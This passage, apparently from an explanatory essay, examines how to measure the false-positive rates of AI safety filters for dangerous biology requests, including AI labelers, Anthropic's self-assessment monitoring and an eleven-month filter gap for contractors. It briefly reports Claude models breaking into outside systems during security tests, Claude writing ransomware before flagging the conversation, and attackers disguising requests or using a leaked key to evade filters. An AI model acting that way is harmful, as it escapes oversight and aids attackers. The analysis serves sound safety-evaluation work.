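For simplicity, this calculation assumes that the three reviewers in the example are equally reliable. A request with one vote out of three starts with a 33% probability of being dangerous, and a request with two votes starts at 67%, which gives an expected total of 130 dangerous requests. In step 1, weighting the votes by these probabilities implies that each reviewer recognises 64% of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 5.4% of harmless ones. Step 2 then lowers the probability for a single vote from 33% to 20%, because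 a lone vote is more likely to be one reviewer's mistake than a dangerous request that the other two missed.

| Votes for "dangerous" | Requests | Starting guess | After one round | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 100% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 60 | 67% | 89% | 88% |
| 1 | 150 | 33% | 20% | 16% |
| 0 | 750 | 0% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

The final probabilities add up to about 119 dangerous requests, so about 88% of the blocks were wrong. In the full model, each reviewer has their own error rates, so a lone vote from someone who flags a quarter of all requests would count for less than one from someone who rarely flags anything.

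The model assumes that reviewers make their mistakes independently. If two virologists tend to make the same mistake and a threat analyst doesn't, the calculation may rate the virologists as accurate and the analyst as unreliable, even where the analyst is right. Adding some requests with known labels makes this less likely. The model also assumes that every request has a right answer. If the analyst simply tolerates less risk than the virologists, the model will give the analyst a high error rate.

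### Keeping the spread of votes

A company can avoid choosing a rule by keeping the votes themselves as the label, as Aroyo and colleagues did. It might then record the virologist's question about how viruses adapt to new hosts as "one of three reviewers said dangerous". If the company averages the share of "dangerous" votes over all 1,000 blocks, it gets 13% dangerous and 87% wrongly blocked.

This is the most honest way to record a difference in values, because it doesn't treat the minority as mistaken. But the share of votes isn't the probability of danger. In the example above, a request with one vote out of three had only a 16% chance of being dangerous. Three votes also give only a rough estimate of what experts in general think. DICES had 104 ratings of every conversation after removing unreliable raters, but getting that many from vetted biologists would be too expensive for any company.

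Engineers will still need a yes-or-no label for some purposes, such as counting false positives. They can calculate one from the votes, which would be lost if only the label were kept. Publishing the four counts (40, 60, 150 and 750) would let readers apply whichever rule they prefer.

### Why dropping disputed requests flatters the classifier

Dropping the requests that reviewers can't agree on gives cleaner labels, but it can inflate a classifier's measured accuracy because classifiers often get those requests wrong. For one of its test sets, *WildGuard* kept only responses on which the labelers agreed sufficiently. Suppose a classifier is right about 95% of 800 undisputed requests and 65% of 200 disputed ones. Its accuracy is 89% on the full set and 95% without the disputed requests.

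The same thing can happen when researchers measure how often models cause harm. Kim and colleagues found that 17.5% of responses were harmful when they left out the disputed ones, and 23.6% when they included them. The fifth rater had called 40% of the disputed responses harmful, a much higher rate than among the responses everybody agreed on.

Reviewers split on 210 of the 1,000 blocks in the invented dataset, and 150 of those are false positives under majority voting. Dropping all 210 reduces the number of false positives from 900 to 750, and the false-positive rate from 0.09% to about 0.075%. If reviewers were unanimous about only 5 of the 20 dangerous requests that got through, also dropping the other 15 would raise recall from 83% to 89% (40 out of 45).

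Dropping the disputed requests would worsen the false discovery rate from 90% to 95%, because it removes more than half of the correctly blocked requests but only a sixth of the false positives. A company could therefore make its filter look better by dropping disputed requests and publishing only the false-positive rate and recall. If it has no good way to settle the disputes, it can report worst-case bounds for the false discovery rate, which here are 75% and 96%.

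## Using AI models to label at scale

By the earlier estimate, two experts could label all 1,000 blocked requests in the invented dataset for $75,000. Labeling the 999,000 allowed requests the same way would cost about $75 million, so a company that wants labels for most of its traffic has to get them from AI models. Real searches can be even larger. After Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for similar cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. Reviewing those transcripts at 15 minutes each would have taken one person more than 1,000 years of full-time work.

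Models can also check conversations that a company's staff aren't allowed to read. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a service that flags misuse for customers with zero data retention while the conversations stay in the customers' own cloud. Anthropic's staff presumably can't verify those flags unless the customer shows them the text. And when a model reads the conversations first, fewer people have to spend their days reading descriptions of mass killing or child abuse.

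### Turning a policy into a prompt

The company writes its definition of danger into a prompt, much as it would write a rubric for experts. It gives a strong model this prompt, everything the filter received, and a replayed answer if there is one, and asks for a label and a reason. People then label a random sample of the same requests without seeing the model's labels, and the company uses the differences to correct the model's total. The Next Web reported that Anthropic did a simpler version of this, in which Claude Sonnet 5 screened contractors' chats and staff read some of them.

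Small changes to a judge model's prompt can greatly change how many answers it labels harmful. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 12 prompts with the same definition of harm, having Claude Sonnet 4.6 use each one to judge six models' answers to 400 test requests. Depending on the prompt, Claude labeled between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful. Prompts that described the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist" gave higher rates than those that described it as a "senior AI safety evaluator", although the prompts also differed in other wording.

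The choice of prompt changed the harmful rate most for copyright requests. For chemical and biological requests, the rate varied by only 4.3 percentage points, but it averaged 5.5%, so the choice of prompt could still nearly double the number of answers counted as dangerous. Zhang had no human labels to compare with and so couldn't tell which prompt was right.

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) rewrote safety policies without changing their meaning, as three people confirmed. They asked AI judges to apply both versions to the same records of AI agents at work. With four small models, the rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, not counting changes that came from rerunning the same prompt. Between 18% and 43% of the changed verdicts were on cases that people found clear. For three of the four models, the worst rewrite only moved the policy's exceptions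 to a section at the front.

The much larger GPT-5.6 Sol showed no such extra changes, which is a good reason to pay for a strong model. All the judges responded to real changes in policy. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, nearly always from unsafe to safe. A company should therefore settle its definition of danger before refining the phrasing.

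Examples in the prompt can also bias a judge. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a model that marked answers as right or wrong. When most of the examples were marked right, the model accepted far more answers than people did, which raised the measured accuracy by 26.8 percentage points on one test. Examples that were mostly marked wrong had no comparable effect. Nobody knows if the same is true of danger labels, but using equal numbers of dangerous and harmless examples and trying several sets takes little effort.

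### Anthropic's self-assessment method

In October 2026 Anthropic published a cheap way to label nearly every conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude rates a conversation immediately after responding. The system adds a short instruction that the user doesn't see, and Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review it. Claude also gives a one-sentence explanation.

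Self-assessment takes little extra computing power because Claude has just processed the conversation and the results are still in memory. A separate safety model would have to reread the conversation, which can take almost a quarter of a system's computing power. Self-assessment adds less than 2%, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026).

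Claude learned to do this from a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which read Anthropic's full safety rules and wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate. A second stage of training used simulated conversations and rewarded Claude for getting the format, category and other details right. One reward depended on how close Claude's priority score was to the stronger model's.

Anthropic compared Fable 5's self-assessments with the labels of a stronger prompted classifier, an ordinary model given the rules in a prompt. At a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations the classifier marked as potentially harmful and 94% of those it marked as high priority. These figures measure agreement with another model rather than recall against expert judgment. Suppose the classifier catches 80% of the conversations experts would call harmful, and self-assessment catches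 none of those the classifier misses. Self-assessment would then catch 78% of 80%, or about 62%, of the harmful conversations.

The 1% has the same limitation. Some of those "false positives" might be harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed. If that classifier wrongly flags a question about vaccines and Fable 5 does too, Fable 5's flag counts as correct. Anthropic also trained Fable 5 to imitate a stronger model's assessments, so high agreement with a stronger model partly measures how well the training worked.

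With the false-positive rate held at 1%, the share of harmful conversations flagged rose from about 16% for the smallest of four model sizes to 96% for the largest. Anthropic also removed all examples of cyberattacks or fraud from the training data, and the model still caught nearly as many conversations of the missing kind. This suggests the model hasn't just memorised a list of forbidden topics, but it may still miss anything the stronger model doesn't recognise as harmful.

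People check some of the results. Every night, the system groups the flags by organisation, and accounts with several high-priority flags in a day go to Anthropic's safety team. One API customer was responsible for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, self-assessment also led Anthropic to a gang that was using Claude to automate romance scams. These cases are good evidence that the system finds real harm, some of which other tools had missed. They can't show how much it misses, because the safety team reviews accounts that already have flags.

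A 1% false-positive rate is low enough for choosing which requests people should review, but too high for labeling ordinary traffic without further checks. In the invented dataset, self-assessment would flag about 94 of the 120 dangerous requests, along with about 10,000 harmless ones. The policy violations that Anthropic looks for are probably more common than dangerous requests are in this dataset, but someone would still have to separate the real violations from the false positives.

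The priority score doesn't measure danger either. Another article on the same site, *难怪Claude突然封号！Anthropic自曝：你聊的每句话，它都在后台悄悄举报* (2026), describes a user who asked for a program to encrypt a folder, supposedly for a security exercise. The user then asked Claude to make it delete the originals, leave a ransom note and spread to other computers. Claude wrote the program, then gave the conversation the top score of 10. In another example, Claude refused a harmful request and gave it a 5. A lower score makes sense if the aim is to find urgent cases, since the user got nothing. But a reviewer who treated the score as a danger label might count a blocked request as less dangerous because the block had worked.

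Self-assessment also happens only after Claude responds. If a separate classifier blocks a request before Claude writes anything, the company would need to replay the request to get a self-assessment.

### When the labeler repeats the filter's mistakes

According to Anthropic's account of Claude's safeguards, its filters are Claude models prompted or fine-tuned to detect particular violations. A company that uses another Claude model to label the blocked requests may therefore be checking the filter with a very similar model. Anthropic has also used self-assessment to improve its other classifiers, which is sensible, but the same assessments would then be a poor test of whether those classifiers were right.

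Suppose that the filter in the invented dataset overreacts to the word "pathogen", and that the labeler does too. It calls 200 of the 900 wrongly blocked requests dangerous. It also falls for 12 of the 20 disguised requests that fooled the filter:

| | Correct labels | Labels that share the filter's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked and dangerous | 100 | 300 |
| Blocked but not dangerous | 900 | 700 |
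| Allowed but dangerous | 20 | 8 |
| False discovery rate | 90% | 70% |
| Recall | 83% | 97% |

Both rates look better than they should, and neither would make the company suspicious. Labeling mistakes are easier to notice when they are unrelated to the filter's mistakes. If the labeler wrongly flagged a random 1% of harmless requests, it would report about 10,000 dangerous requests that the filter had missed. Recall would then appear to be about 1%, and somebody would surely investigate.

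If a company wants to know whether its filter follows its written rules, the labeling model should use the same rules. But agreement between the two models is not evidence that the rules are sensible. If the rules forbid all questions about viruses, for example, both models will label a virologist's question as dangerous.

Using a rival company's model may help less than one would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. For *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim asked models to choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on a general test. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means the errors were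 unrelated and 1 means the models always erred together. Overall, the errors of strong models from different companies were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models.

Hossain and colleagues convert this correlation into an effective number of independent judges:

effective judges = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

On pairs of answers from a safety dataset, the errors of the same three models had a correlation of 0.60, which made the models equivalent to 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.60), or about 1.4 independent judges. They were also less accurate on these pairs, averaging 71%, and their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. Ten judges built from smaller, openly available models had less correlated errors on the general test, but were still equivalent to only about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar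 loss of independence on a different task. All nine of its judges were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

Even different types of AI system may make the same labelling errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with a specialised judging model and found that the language models repeated nearly all of the specialised model's confident errors. The study couldn't identify the cause. The judges may all have read the instructions too literally, or the human labels may have followed unwritten conventions.

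Mixing strong and weak models improves accuracy somewhat, but not enough for reference labels. Hossain and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.07) between the two groups' errors on the general test. On the safety pairs, a panel of six strong and five weaker models chose correctly 71.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the six strong models alone.

A model may be less reliable when it judges a replayed answer from its own family. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) builds on earlier research that found judges tend to be overconfident in answers from related models. That research is about which answers people prefer, so it may not apply to judging danger. A company can check for this problem by having two unrelated models judge the same replayed answers and sending the disagreements to experts. It should also send some of the agreements, since these will include any mistakes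 the two models share.

### How closely AI judges match people

Studies that compare AI judges with people give very different results. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), two researchers labeled 200 answers as safe or unsafe without seeing any automated labels, and GPT-4o-mini agreed with 93% of their final labels. But in 13 of the 14 disagreements, the model had missed harm that the people saw. A labeler that tends to miss harm would count some correct blocks as mistakes and overlook some harmful requests that the filter allowed, so the filter would look worse than it is on blocked requests and better than it is on allowed ones.

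AI labelers can also mark harmless content as harmful. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a model rated replies in 100 counselling conversations. It caught 91.5% to 95.2% of the replies that people considered harmful, but its overall agreement with them was only 77.9% to 86.8%, with a kappa between 0.33 and 0.39. This suggests it wrongly flagged a large share of the harmless replies. A company that tested its labeler only on harmful examples would have missed these false flags.

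Accuracy also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found that AI judges were more reliable on obvious harms such as violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. Many blocked biology requests are probably more like the regulated advice, because a reader needs specialist knowledge to see what is wrong with them. The judges' consistency also varied with the language and style of the text. If 300 of the blocked requests are in Chinese, experts should check enough of them to measure the model's errors on Chinese requests separately.

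AI judges often disagree with one another too. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), kappa between pairs of automated safety judges ranged from 0.47 to 0.66, although their averages over many samples showed broadly similar trends. A company has to use its own experts to measure how accurate its labeler is on its own blocked requests, rather than rely on published figures, and repeat this after changing the model, the prompt or the filter.

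### Correcting the model's total

Once experts have labeled a random sample, the company can use it to correct the model's total. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2023 called prediction-powered inference. It starts with the model's result for every request, then subtracts the amount by which the model overcounted in the sample:

corrected share = model's share of all requests − (model's share of the sample − experts' share of the sample)

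Suppose a model labels 160 of 1,000 blocked requests (16%) as dangerous. Experts then read a random 200 of the 1,000. The model labeled 32 of these as dangerous (16%), but the experts label only 20 as dangerous (10%). The model overcounted by 6 percentage points, so the corrected share for all 1,000 requests is 16% − 6 points = 10%. The false discovery rate is therefore 90%, not the 84% implied by the model's labels.

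The model's labels help when the experts' sample is unrepresentative by chance. In this example it isn't, and the sample alone gives the same 10% as the formula. If the 200 requests had included 36 that the model flagged and 22 that the experts called dangerous, the experts' figure would be 11%. But the model would have flagged 18% of the sample and only 16% of all blocks, so the sample would probably contain too many dangerous requests. The formula would lower the estimate to 16% − (18% − 11%) = 9%.

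This adjustment went too far, because the model's flags are only a rough guide to danger. A refined version multiplies the adjustment by a weight that depends on how closely the model's labels follow the experts':

corrected share = experts' share of the sample + weight × (model's share of all requests − model's share of the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 leaves out the model's labels. Suppose the experts and the model both label 18 requests dangerous in a typical sample of 200, the model flags another 14, and the experts find 2 that it missed. The best weight is then about 0.55, and the estimate from the unlucky sample becomes 11% + 0.55 × (16% − 18%), or 9.9%.

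With those labels, the experts' sample alone would have a margin of error of about 3.7 percentage points. The original formula reduces it to 3.4, and the weighted version to 2.8. To get the same precision without the model, experts would have to read about 310 requests instead of 200. That saving is useful but much smaller than a company might hope for from a model that labels every request. A more accurate model that disagreed with the experts on only 4 of the 200 requests could reduce the margin to about 1.8 points.

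*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the original formula gives the right answer on average however poor the model is, because the experts' sample measures the model's bias. This holds only if the sample is random. Suppose the experts instead read the 160 requests that the model flagged and found 90 of them dangerous. The model's share of that sample is 100% and the experts' share is about 56%, so the formula gives 16% − 44 points, or −28%. A negative share is obviously impossible, but a sample of appeals could produce an equally wrong figure that looked normal. If the company wants experts to read more of the suspicious requests, it has to weight the results, as in stratified sampling.

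The method also needs enough expert labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 and cites research showing that, with very few labels, the method can do worse than using the expert labels alone. A random 15 blocks from the invented dataset would contain one or two dangerous requests, so 15 is far too few for this purpose.

Correcting the total doesn't correct the individual labels. In the example, about 70 of the 160 requests that the model labeled dangerous are harmless, and the company doesn't know which ones. If engineers train the next filter on all 160, they will teach it to block those 70 again.

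Any mistakes the experts make also carry over into the corrected share. If knowing about the blocks makes the experts too suspicious, as in the earlier example, and the share they label dangerous rises from 10% to 14.5%, the formula will also give 14.5%, even if the model labeled every request correctly.

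## Estimating how rare dangerous requests are

In the invented dataset, only 10% of the blocks were right. That share depends partly on how good the filter is, and just as much on how many dangerous requests people send. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the relationship:

share of blocks that are right = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

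The numerator is the share of all traffic that is dangerous and blocked. The denominator is that share plus the share that is harmless and blocked. With a base rate of 0.012%, a recall of 83.3% and a false-positive rate of 0.09%, the filter rightly blocks 0.01% of traffic and wrongly blocks 0.09%. One in ten blocked requests is therefore dangerous, which matches the count of 100 in 1,000.

The same filter gives very different results if the base rate changes. This table keeps its recall and false-positive rate fixed and varies the number of dangerous requests in a million:

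| Dangerous requests per million | Rightly blocked | Wrongly blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8,333 | 891 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 833 | 899 | 48% |
| 120 | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| 10 | 8 | 900 | 0.9% |

Two companies could install this filter and report false discovery rates of 10% and 99% only because one has more attackers among its users. A company's rate could also rise from one year to the next even if the company changed nothing.

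When dangerous requests are this rare, catching more of them barely raises the share of blocks that are correct. If the filter caught all 120 dangerous requests instead of 100, that share would rise only from 10% to 12%. To make half the blocks correct, the company would have to cut the number of wrong ones from 900 to 100.

### When labeling errors outnumber dangerous requests

To find the base rate, the company also has to know how many dangerous requests it allowed. Suppose an AI labeler reads all 999,000 allowed requests, 20 of which are dangerous. It recognises 90% of dangerous requests and clears 99% of harmless ones, which would be a good result on most of the tests described earlier. It therefore flags about 10,008 requests, of which 18 are dangerous and about 9,990 are harmless. The company would conclude that 1% of its allowed traffic is dangerous, when the true figure is 0.002%.

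Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, for doctors who estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

The top line subtracts the flags that harmless requests would produce by themselves, here 1% of traffic, which leaves 0.00178%. Dividing by 0.89 then corrects for the dangerous requests that the labeler missed and gives 0.002%, or 20 requests.

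The correction works perfectly here because the labeler's error rates are known exactly. In practice a company has to estimate them, and a tiny mistake about specificity ruins the answer:

| Specificity the company assumes | Estimated dangerous requests among those allowed |
|---|---|
| 98.9% | −1,104 |
| 99.0% (correct) | 20 |
| 99.1% | 1,141 |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point shifts the estimate by about 1,120 requests, which is 56 times the true number. The company can at least see from the negative figure that something has gone wrong, but the figure of 1,141 looks plausible, and somebody might publish it.

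Experts would have to label about 38,000 harmless requests to estimate the specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point. To narrow the corrected estimate's margin of error to 20 requests, they would have to label about 120 million, while labeling all the allowed traffic would take fewer than one million labels. Even if the company knew that the specificity was exactly 99%, chance alone could move the number of false flags by about 195 in either direction, and the corrected estimate by about 220.

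The same mistake barely changes the estimate when dangerous requests are common. Among the 1,000 blocked requests, where one in ten is dangerous, assuming a specificity of 99.1% instead of 99% changes the estimate from 10% to 10.1%. A labeler that is accurate enough for blocked traffic can therefore be far too inaccurate for allowed traffic.

For allowed traffic, the labeler is better used as a first screen, with experts reading everything it flags. Having two experts read all 10,008 flagged requests would cost about $750,000 at the rate assumed earlier. They would find the 18 dangerous ones, and dividing by the labeler's recall of 90% gives 20. False flags would take up the experts' time but no longer distort the estimate, as long as the experts themselves make no false alarms. The estimate now depends mainly on the labeler's recall, and mistakes about that are much less damaging. If its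 recall were 45%, the true number would be 40 instead of 20.

### 133 million exchanges without a biology filter

Anthropic ran a screen of this kind in 2026, after finding that its biology filters had been off for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed the gap in August. Between May 2025 and April 2026, about 50,000 people had around 133 million exchanges with models that lacked a blocking biology classifier, according to The Next Web. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations, not just rate a fixed set of answers.

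The setting that turned off the blocks also turned off logging of what the classifiers would have flagged. If Anthropic had estimated the rate of dangerous requests during those months by dividing flags by traffic, it would have counted all 133 million exchanges as harmless.

To find out what it had missed, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent in the retained transcripts and flag harmful biology. Sonnet 5 marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

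| Who produced the transcript | Flagged | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | – |
| Red-teamers testing the safeguards | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have been dual use. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the risk of an attack, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the reasoning is that somebody building a biological weapon would need the model's help repeatedly over weeks. The blogger thezvi (2026) doubts this in *Anthropic Risk Report*, because a group that had solved every problem but one might get what it needed from a single conversation. If so, a short transcript is weak evidence that the conversation was harmless.

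### What finding no cases can show

If a share *p* of people are malicious, the chance that a random group of *n* people contains none is

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*np*)

This chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so a group with no malicious people would be quite surprising if *p* were higher than 3 ÷ *n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the earlier limit of 3 in 10,000 comes from it.

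For the contractors, the rule gives an upper limit of 3 in 133 million exchanges or 3 in 50,000 people. The second figure is far more trustworthy because the rule assumes that cases are independent, and a contractor who wanted a weapon would probably have sent many requests. The average contractor had about 2,660 exchanges. If three of the 50,000 contractors were malicious and each sent 50 dangerous requests, there would be 150 dangerous exchanges, 50 times the limit calculated from exchanges.

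Both limits also assume that the review would have caught every malicious contractor. (If it did, the number among these 50,000 people was simply zero, and the limit is a statement about other people like them.) If the review would have caught only some, the limit has to be divided by that share:

| Share of malicious contractors the review would catch | Upper limit on malicious contractors |
|---|---|
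| 100% | 3 in 50,000 |
| 50% | 6 in 50,000 |
| 10% | 30 in 50,000, or 1 in about 1,700 |

Two things suggest that the share was below 100%. First, both rud.is and the Chinese technology site 机器之心's *刚刚，Anthropic报告泄露Model 2，比Mythos 5更强的内部模型* (2026) describe a review of transcripts that Anthropic had kept, and such a review could not have caught anyone whose transcripts were gone. Second, Sonnet 5 flagged very little. The classifier that Cunningham and colleagues ran on ordinary traffic in December 2025 flagged 0.05% of queries, and at that rate it would have flagged about 66,000 of the contractors' exchanges. The comparison is rough, because one transcript can contain many exchanges and contractors ask for different things than ordinary users do. Still, a screen that flags so rarely probably misses some real cases in exchange for fewer false alarms.

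A similar search by Anthropic missed an incident. In July 2026, the company used an AI agent to scan about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and disclosed three incidents. Anthropic noticed only later, while gathering material for METR, that the search had overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The scan had therefore found at most three-quarters of the incidents, and nothing in its results would have shown that any were missing.

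Anthropic could estimate Sonnet 5's recall from the red-team transcripts. Some red-teamers were assigned to ask for dangerous biology, so Anthropic could sample their conversations, have experts mark the dangerous ones, and count how many of those Sonnet 5 had flagged. The estimate would probably be a little too high, because someone really trying to build a weapon would try harder to sound innocent.

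The red-team transcripts are also where a malicious contractor could most easily have hidden, because their requests for dangerous biology would have looked like part of the job. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic acknowledges in its report that many vendors could not have stopped even the less capable kind of attacker it worries about. A footnote adds that such a person could probably have got hired, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

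Staff read 30 of the 378 flagged red-team transcripts. If none of the 30 was concerning, a calculation like the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 35 concerning transcripts in the whole group. Reading the other 348 would have taken a few days and might not have settled much, because a malicious red-teamer and an honest one could type the same words. Checking who the red-teamers were and whether their requests matched their assignments would probably reveal more.

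### From contractors to the public

Even a perfect review would have measured malice only among contractors. Contractors give their names to an employer, work on assigned tasks and know that the company will study their conversations. Anonymous customers might feel freer to ask for something dangerous. But contractors get paid to test a model's limits and may have more time and skill to get around them.

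In April 2026, somebody outside Anthropic reported that a few people at data-labelling vendors had used a software flaw to get an access key. The key let them use models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks with no biology classifiers to block requests. Nobody has shown that they wanted it for weapons, and thezvi suspects that the likelier danger was copying the model's abilities. The case shows that some contractors will break the rules, and that a review aimed at biology would miss most of them.

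Published figures for ordinary users are even harder to turn into a base rate, because each one counts something different:

| What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|
| Chatbot conversations that people labeled toxic (*ToxicChat*) | 7.22% of conversations |
| Queries flagged by a new weapons classifier (Cunningham and colleagues) | 0.05% of queries |
| Contractor transcripts flagged as high risk | about 0.0009% of exchanges |
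| The same, without Anthropic's own teams and red-teamers | about 0.00005% of exchanges |

The highest of these rates is more than 100,000 times the lowest, and none of them measures malicious use. Most toxic conversations have nothing to do with weapons, and a flag only records a suspicion. Ban statistics don't measure malicious use either, because they include people banned for signing up from an unsupported country. Anthropic says outside researchers who studied ordinary Claude conversations also found breaches of its usage policy or terms of service, but that category covers far more than dangerous requests.

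Threat reports describe selected cases. They can prove that malicious users exist, but calculating a rate also requires knowing how many users the investigators checked and how many cases they missed. The count of 35 research efforts that Anthropic found at adversarial state institutions has the same limitation.

For the most serious danger, Anthropic has estimated how likely an attack is instead of counting requests. According to thezvi, the company puts the chance that a given well-resourced group tries to develop a weapon much worse than Covid-19 at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that a successful weapon is used at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. Anthropic's overall range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is what the calculation gives for ten such groups.

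thezvi thinks several of these numbers are too low, especially the chance that large nations would try and the chance that a weapon would escape by accident. But even if Anthropic is right, they show why an average is a poor guide to this kind of danger. Ten groups with a 1% to 10% chance each would be expected to make between 0.1 and 1 attempts in total. An AI company might go years without receiving a single request from such a project, and then get hundreds in a month. A base rate measured in the quiet years would say almost nothing about that month.

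### How deterrence changes the base rate

The base rate also depends on the filter itself, because people decide whether to ask partly on the basis of what they expect to happen. In a simple model, somebody with harmful aims will try when

chance of a useful answer × its value > effort + chance of detection × cost of detection

A filter lowers the first term and raises the others. This effect depends on what the person believes about the filter, not on whether it works. Anthropic didn't know that its contractors' filters were off, so nobody could have announced it, and anyone who expected a block or an investigation still had the same reason not to try. The absence of known cases is therefore evidence about what people do when they think a filter might be running. If word had spread that 50,000 contractors could ask a leading model anything about biology, more people with bad intentions might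 have applied for the job.

This limits what a company can learn from a shadow deployment or from secretly letting a few requests through. Both methods show which of the requests people sent would have been blocked, but not how many more dangerous requests would arrive if everyone knew the filter was gone. A company could find that out only by telling people, which would be reckless for a filter that blocks requests about weapons.

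Deterrence can also make a filter look worse. Suppose half the people behind the 120 dangerous requests in the invented dataset give up. The filter now rightly blocks 50 requests and still wrongly blocks 900, so its false discovery rate rises from 90% to 95%. Anyone who judged the filter by that rate would think it had got worse, even though it had prevented another 60 attempts that were never logged.

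The opposite can happen when honest users give up. If half the scientists whose requests the filter wrongly blocks stop asking, wrong blocks fall from 900 to 450. The false discovery rate falls to 82% and the false-positive rate halves to 0.045%, although the filter treats biology requests as before and the scientists who stopped asking still don't get the help they wanted.

Some attackers will adapt instead of leaving. Common Dreams quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that sophisticated attackers know AI companies are trying to detect them. If they learn to disguise their requests, the log of blocks can look just as it would if they had stopped:

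| What attackers do | Dangerous requests sent | Rightly blocked | Got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| Half of them give up | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| They disguise their requests better | 120 | 50 | 70 |

If the number of correct blocks falls from 100 to 50, the company may have deterred attackers, or 3.5 times as many dangerous requests may be getting through as before. The company needs evidence from the allowed traffic to tell which happened.

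Attackers can also move to a different model. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, the misuse Anthropic described in its September 2026 threat report involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, not the more heavily guarded Fable. Attackers may have avoided Fable because of its filters, but Fable 5 was also available for only about two of the nine months the report covers. If attackers switched, Fable's base rate fell because the dangerous requests went elsewhere. Anthropic would have to count dangerous requests across all its models to see whether the total fell, and that count would still miss requests sent to a competitor.

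## Turning labels into a reported false-positive rate

Most people see only the percentage a company announces, not the labels behind it. To interpret that percentage, they need to know what the company counted, what it divided the count by, and who decided which requests were harmless. Depending on these choices, two figures that seem to measure the same thing may measure very different things.

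### Anthropic's 0.38% and 0.05%

Two of Anthropic's figures come from its Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained on examples generated from written rules about allowed and forbidden content. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, ran a filter for chemical weapons on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the filter, a difference of 19 conversations. Anthropic noted in its announcement that the increase wasn't statistically significant.

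The 0.05% is the share of all queries that Cunningham and colleagues' newer filter flagged, rightly or wrongly, during a month-long shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They call it a flag rate in some places and a refusal rate in others, and they describe the new system as having a better "false-positive rate" than the old one. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls it a refusal rate "on harmless queries", although it covers harmful queries too.

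The mislabeling may not matter much, because a flag rate can be close to a false-positive rate. A filter can't make more correct flags than there are dangerous requests, so the rest of its flags must be wrong. This gives approximate limits:

flag rate − base rate ≤ false-positive rate ≤ flag rate

A flag rate of 0.05% is 500 flags per million queries. If 120 queries per million are dangerous, as in the invented dataset, at least 380 of those flags are wrong, so the false-positive rate is between 0.038% and 0.05%. With a flag rate of 0.38%, it would be between 0.368% and 0.38%, a range narrow enough for most purposes.

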